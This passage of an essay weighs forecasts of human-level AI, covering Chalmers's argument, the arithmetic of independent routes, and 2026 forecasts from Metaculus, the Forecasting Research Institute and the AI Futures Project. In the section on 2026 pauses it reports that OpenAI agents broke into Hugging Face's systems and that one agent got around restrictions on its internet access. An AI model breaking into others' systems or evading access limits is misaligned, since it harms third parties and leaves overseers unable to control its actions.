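Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of the model, with corrected growth rates, gives 2030. This doesn't yet show that the method works, because the correction uses data from after 2020 and nobody can check the new date until then. The result also can't confirm the biological part of the model, since quite different anchors would have given a similar answer.

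Karnofsky defends even Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he describes as predicting human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. He thought this was impressively close, given that most people at the time would have said human-level AI was nowhere near. His own median estimate when he wrote this was about 2060. But the closeness of Moravec's forecast could have been luck. Moravec expected that computers as fast as a brain would be enough, but such computers existed for about two decades before anything like today's AI systems did.

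### Several routes

Chalmers's premise is true if any route to human-level AI succeeds, so having several routes should make it more likely to be true. The increase is smaller if the routes would fail for the same reasons.

Suppose emulation and machine learning each have a 30% chance of producing human-level AI by some date. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. If they always succeed or fail together, that chance is still only 30%.

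The truth probably lies between these extremes. Both routes need cheap computing, and both would fail if Penrose were right that brains use processes no computer can reproduce. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such shared conditions hold, that neither route can succeed without them, and that each has an independent 60% chance of success with them. Each route still has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84% if the conditions hold, and therefore 42% overall.

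With more routes, the assumption of independence matters more. Four independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. In the example with shared conditions, four routes could give at most a 50% chance, however good each route was.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected in 2021 that AI would arrive before 2050, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. These two possibilities are closer to independent than most, because researchers would have more reason to look elsewhere if deep learning stalled. So far, deep learning has paid off quickly.

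Applying the same arithmetic to Chalmers's two arguments would be a mistake. If the emulation argument and the evolutionary argument each had an independent 30% chance of being sound, there would be a 51% chance that at least one was sound. But the chance of human-level AI arriving before long could be higher, because the conclusion could be true even if neither argument was sound. For example, a machine learning system could reach the human level even if emulation takes a thousand years and the evolution of intelligence was a fluke.

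### The pauses of 2026

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", such as people deciding to stop, and in 2026 AI companies did pause some training. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

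OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes the company as saying that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

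In Chalmers's terms, these were motivational defeaters, because the companies could have continued but chose not to. They were also short. If every company stopped for two months each year, four years of work would take a little under five. That delay could matter for a forecast of 2030 but hardly affects one of "within centuries". To keep human-level AI from arriving within centuries, a pause would have to last for generations and cover everyone able to do the work. Even that wouldn't make Chalmers's conclusion false, because he excludes defeaters.

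There is little sign of such a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. But the American president opposed slowing down, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Anthropic itself had already dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

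The pauses show that defeaters and progress aren't independent. OpenAI stopped because its systems had become capable enough to break into other people's computers. If more capable systems cause worse incidents, people will have more reason to stop as AI approaches the human level, or soon after it gets there. A forecast that assumes nobody will stop could therefore be wrong even if it correctly judges what engineers are able to do.

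Chalmers's long window makes his premises easier to accept, but it also leaves more time for a catastrophe. If a disaster that would permanently end AI research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the total risk is about 1% over ten years and 26% over 300 years. His conclusion sets such disasters aside too, but they affect whether human-level AI will actually exist in 2300.

### Current forecasts

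The best-known forecasts of 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test, does well on written tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
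| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | AI passes an easier Turing test and several set tasks, including a video game | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's dates assume that AI of this kind arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then was 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under the assumption gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so without the assumption the median would be later than 2050.

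The institute's standard is much higher than Chalmers's. A system that did every office job as well as an average employee would count as human-level AI for him but wouldn't meet the institute's standard. Human-level AI by his standard could therefore arrive well before 2050 even if the 2050 date is right. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

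Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part, and more than 1,800 people had answered each of these two questions by late July. Its forecasts are about what will actually happen, so they should already allow for pauses and disasters. The question with the later date requires a physical task that many of today's systems couldn't attempt because they have no hands. Chalmers's definition might not require such a task, because it depends on how one weighs different abilities.

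Kokotajlo's date is for something narrower than human-level AI, because a system could replace every programmer at a company and still be poor at other work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's new forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts come the closest of any here to Chalmers's "absent defeaters", and anyone who expects more pauses would need to add time to them.

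The same update estimates that events have been moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it.

None of these dates depends much on the existence of brains or on the history of evolution. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from measurements such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and how much the systems speed up programmers. The other two forecasts combine many people's judgements. Some of those people may have had brains or evolution in mind, but general scientific progress over centuries can hardly be the basis for a date in 2028 or 2032. In 2021, by contrast, Karnofsky said that Cotra's biological method was the biggest influence on his thinking about dates, apart from his trust in other people's views.

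The older arguments matter more if the recent trends stop. If larger training runs no longer produced better systems after 2030, and nobody knew what to try next, measurements from the 2020s would be of little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who still expected it by 2200 would have to rely mostly on the reasons Chalmers gave in 2010: the brain is a physical system that already has human-level intelligence, evolution produced it without foresight, and a great deal of science can happen in two centuries.
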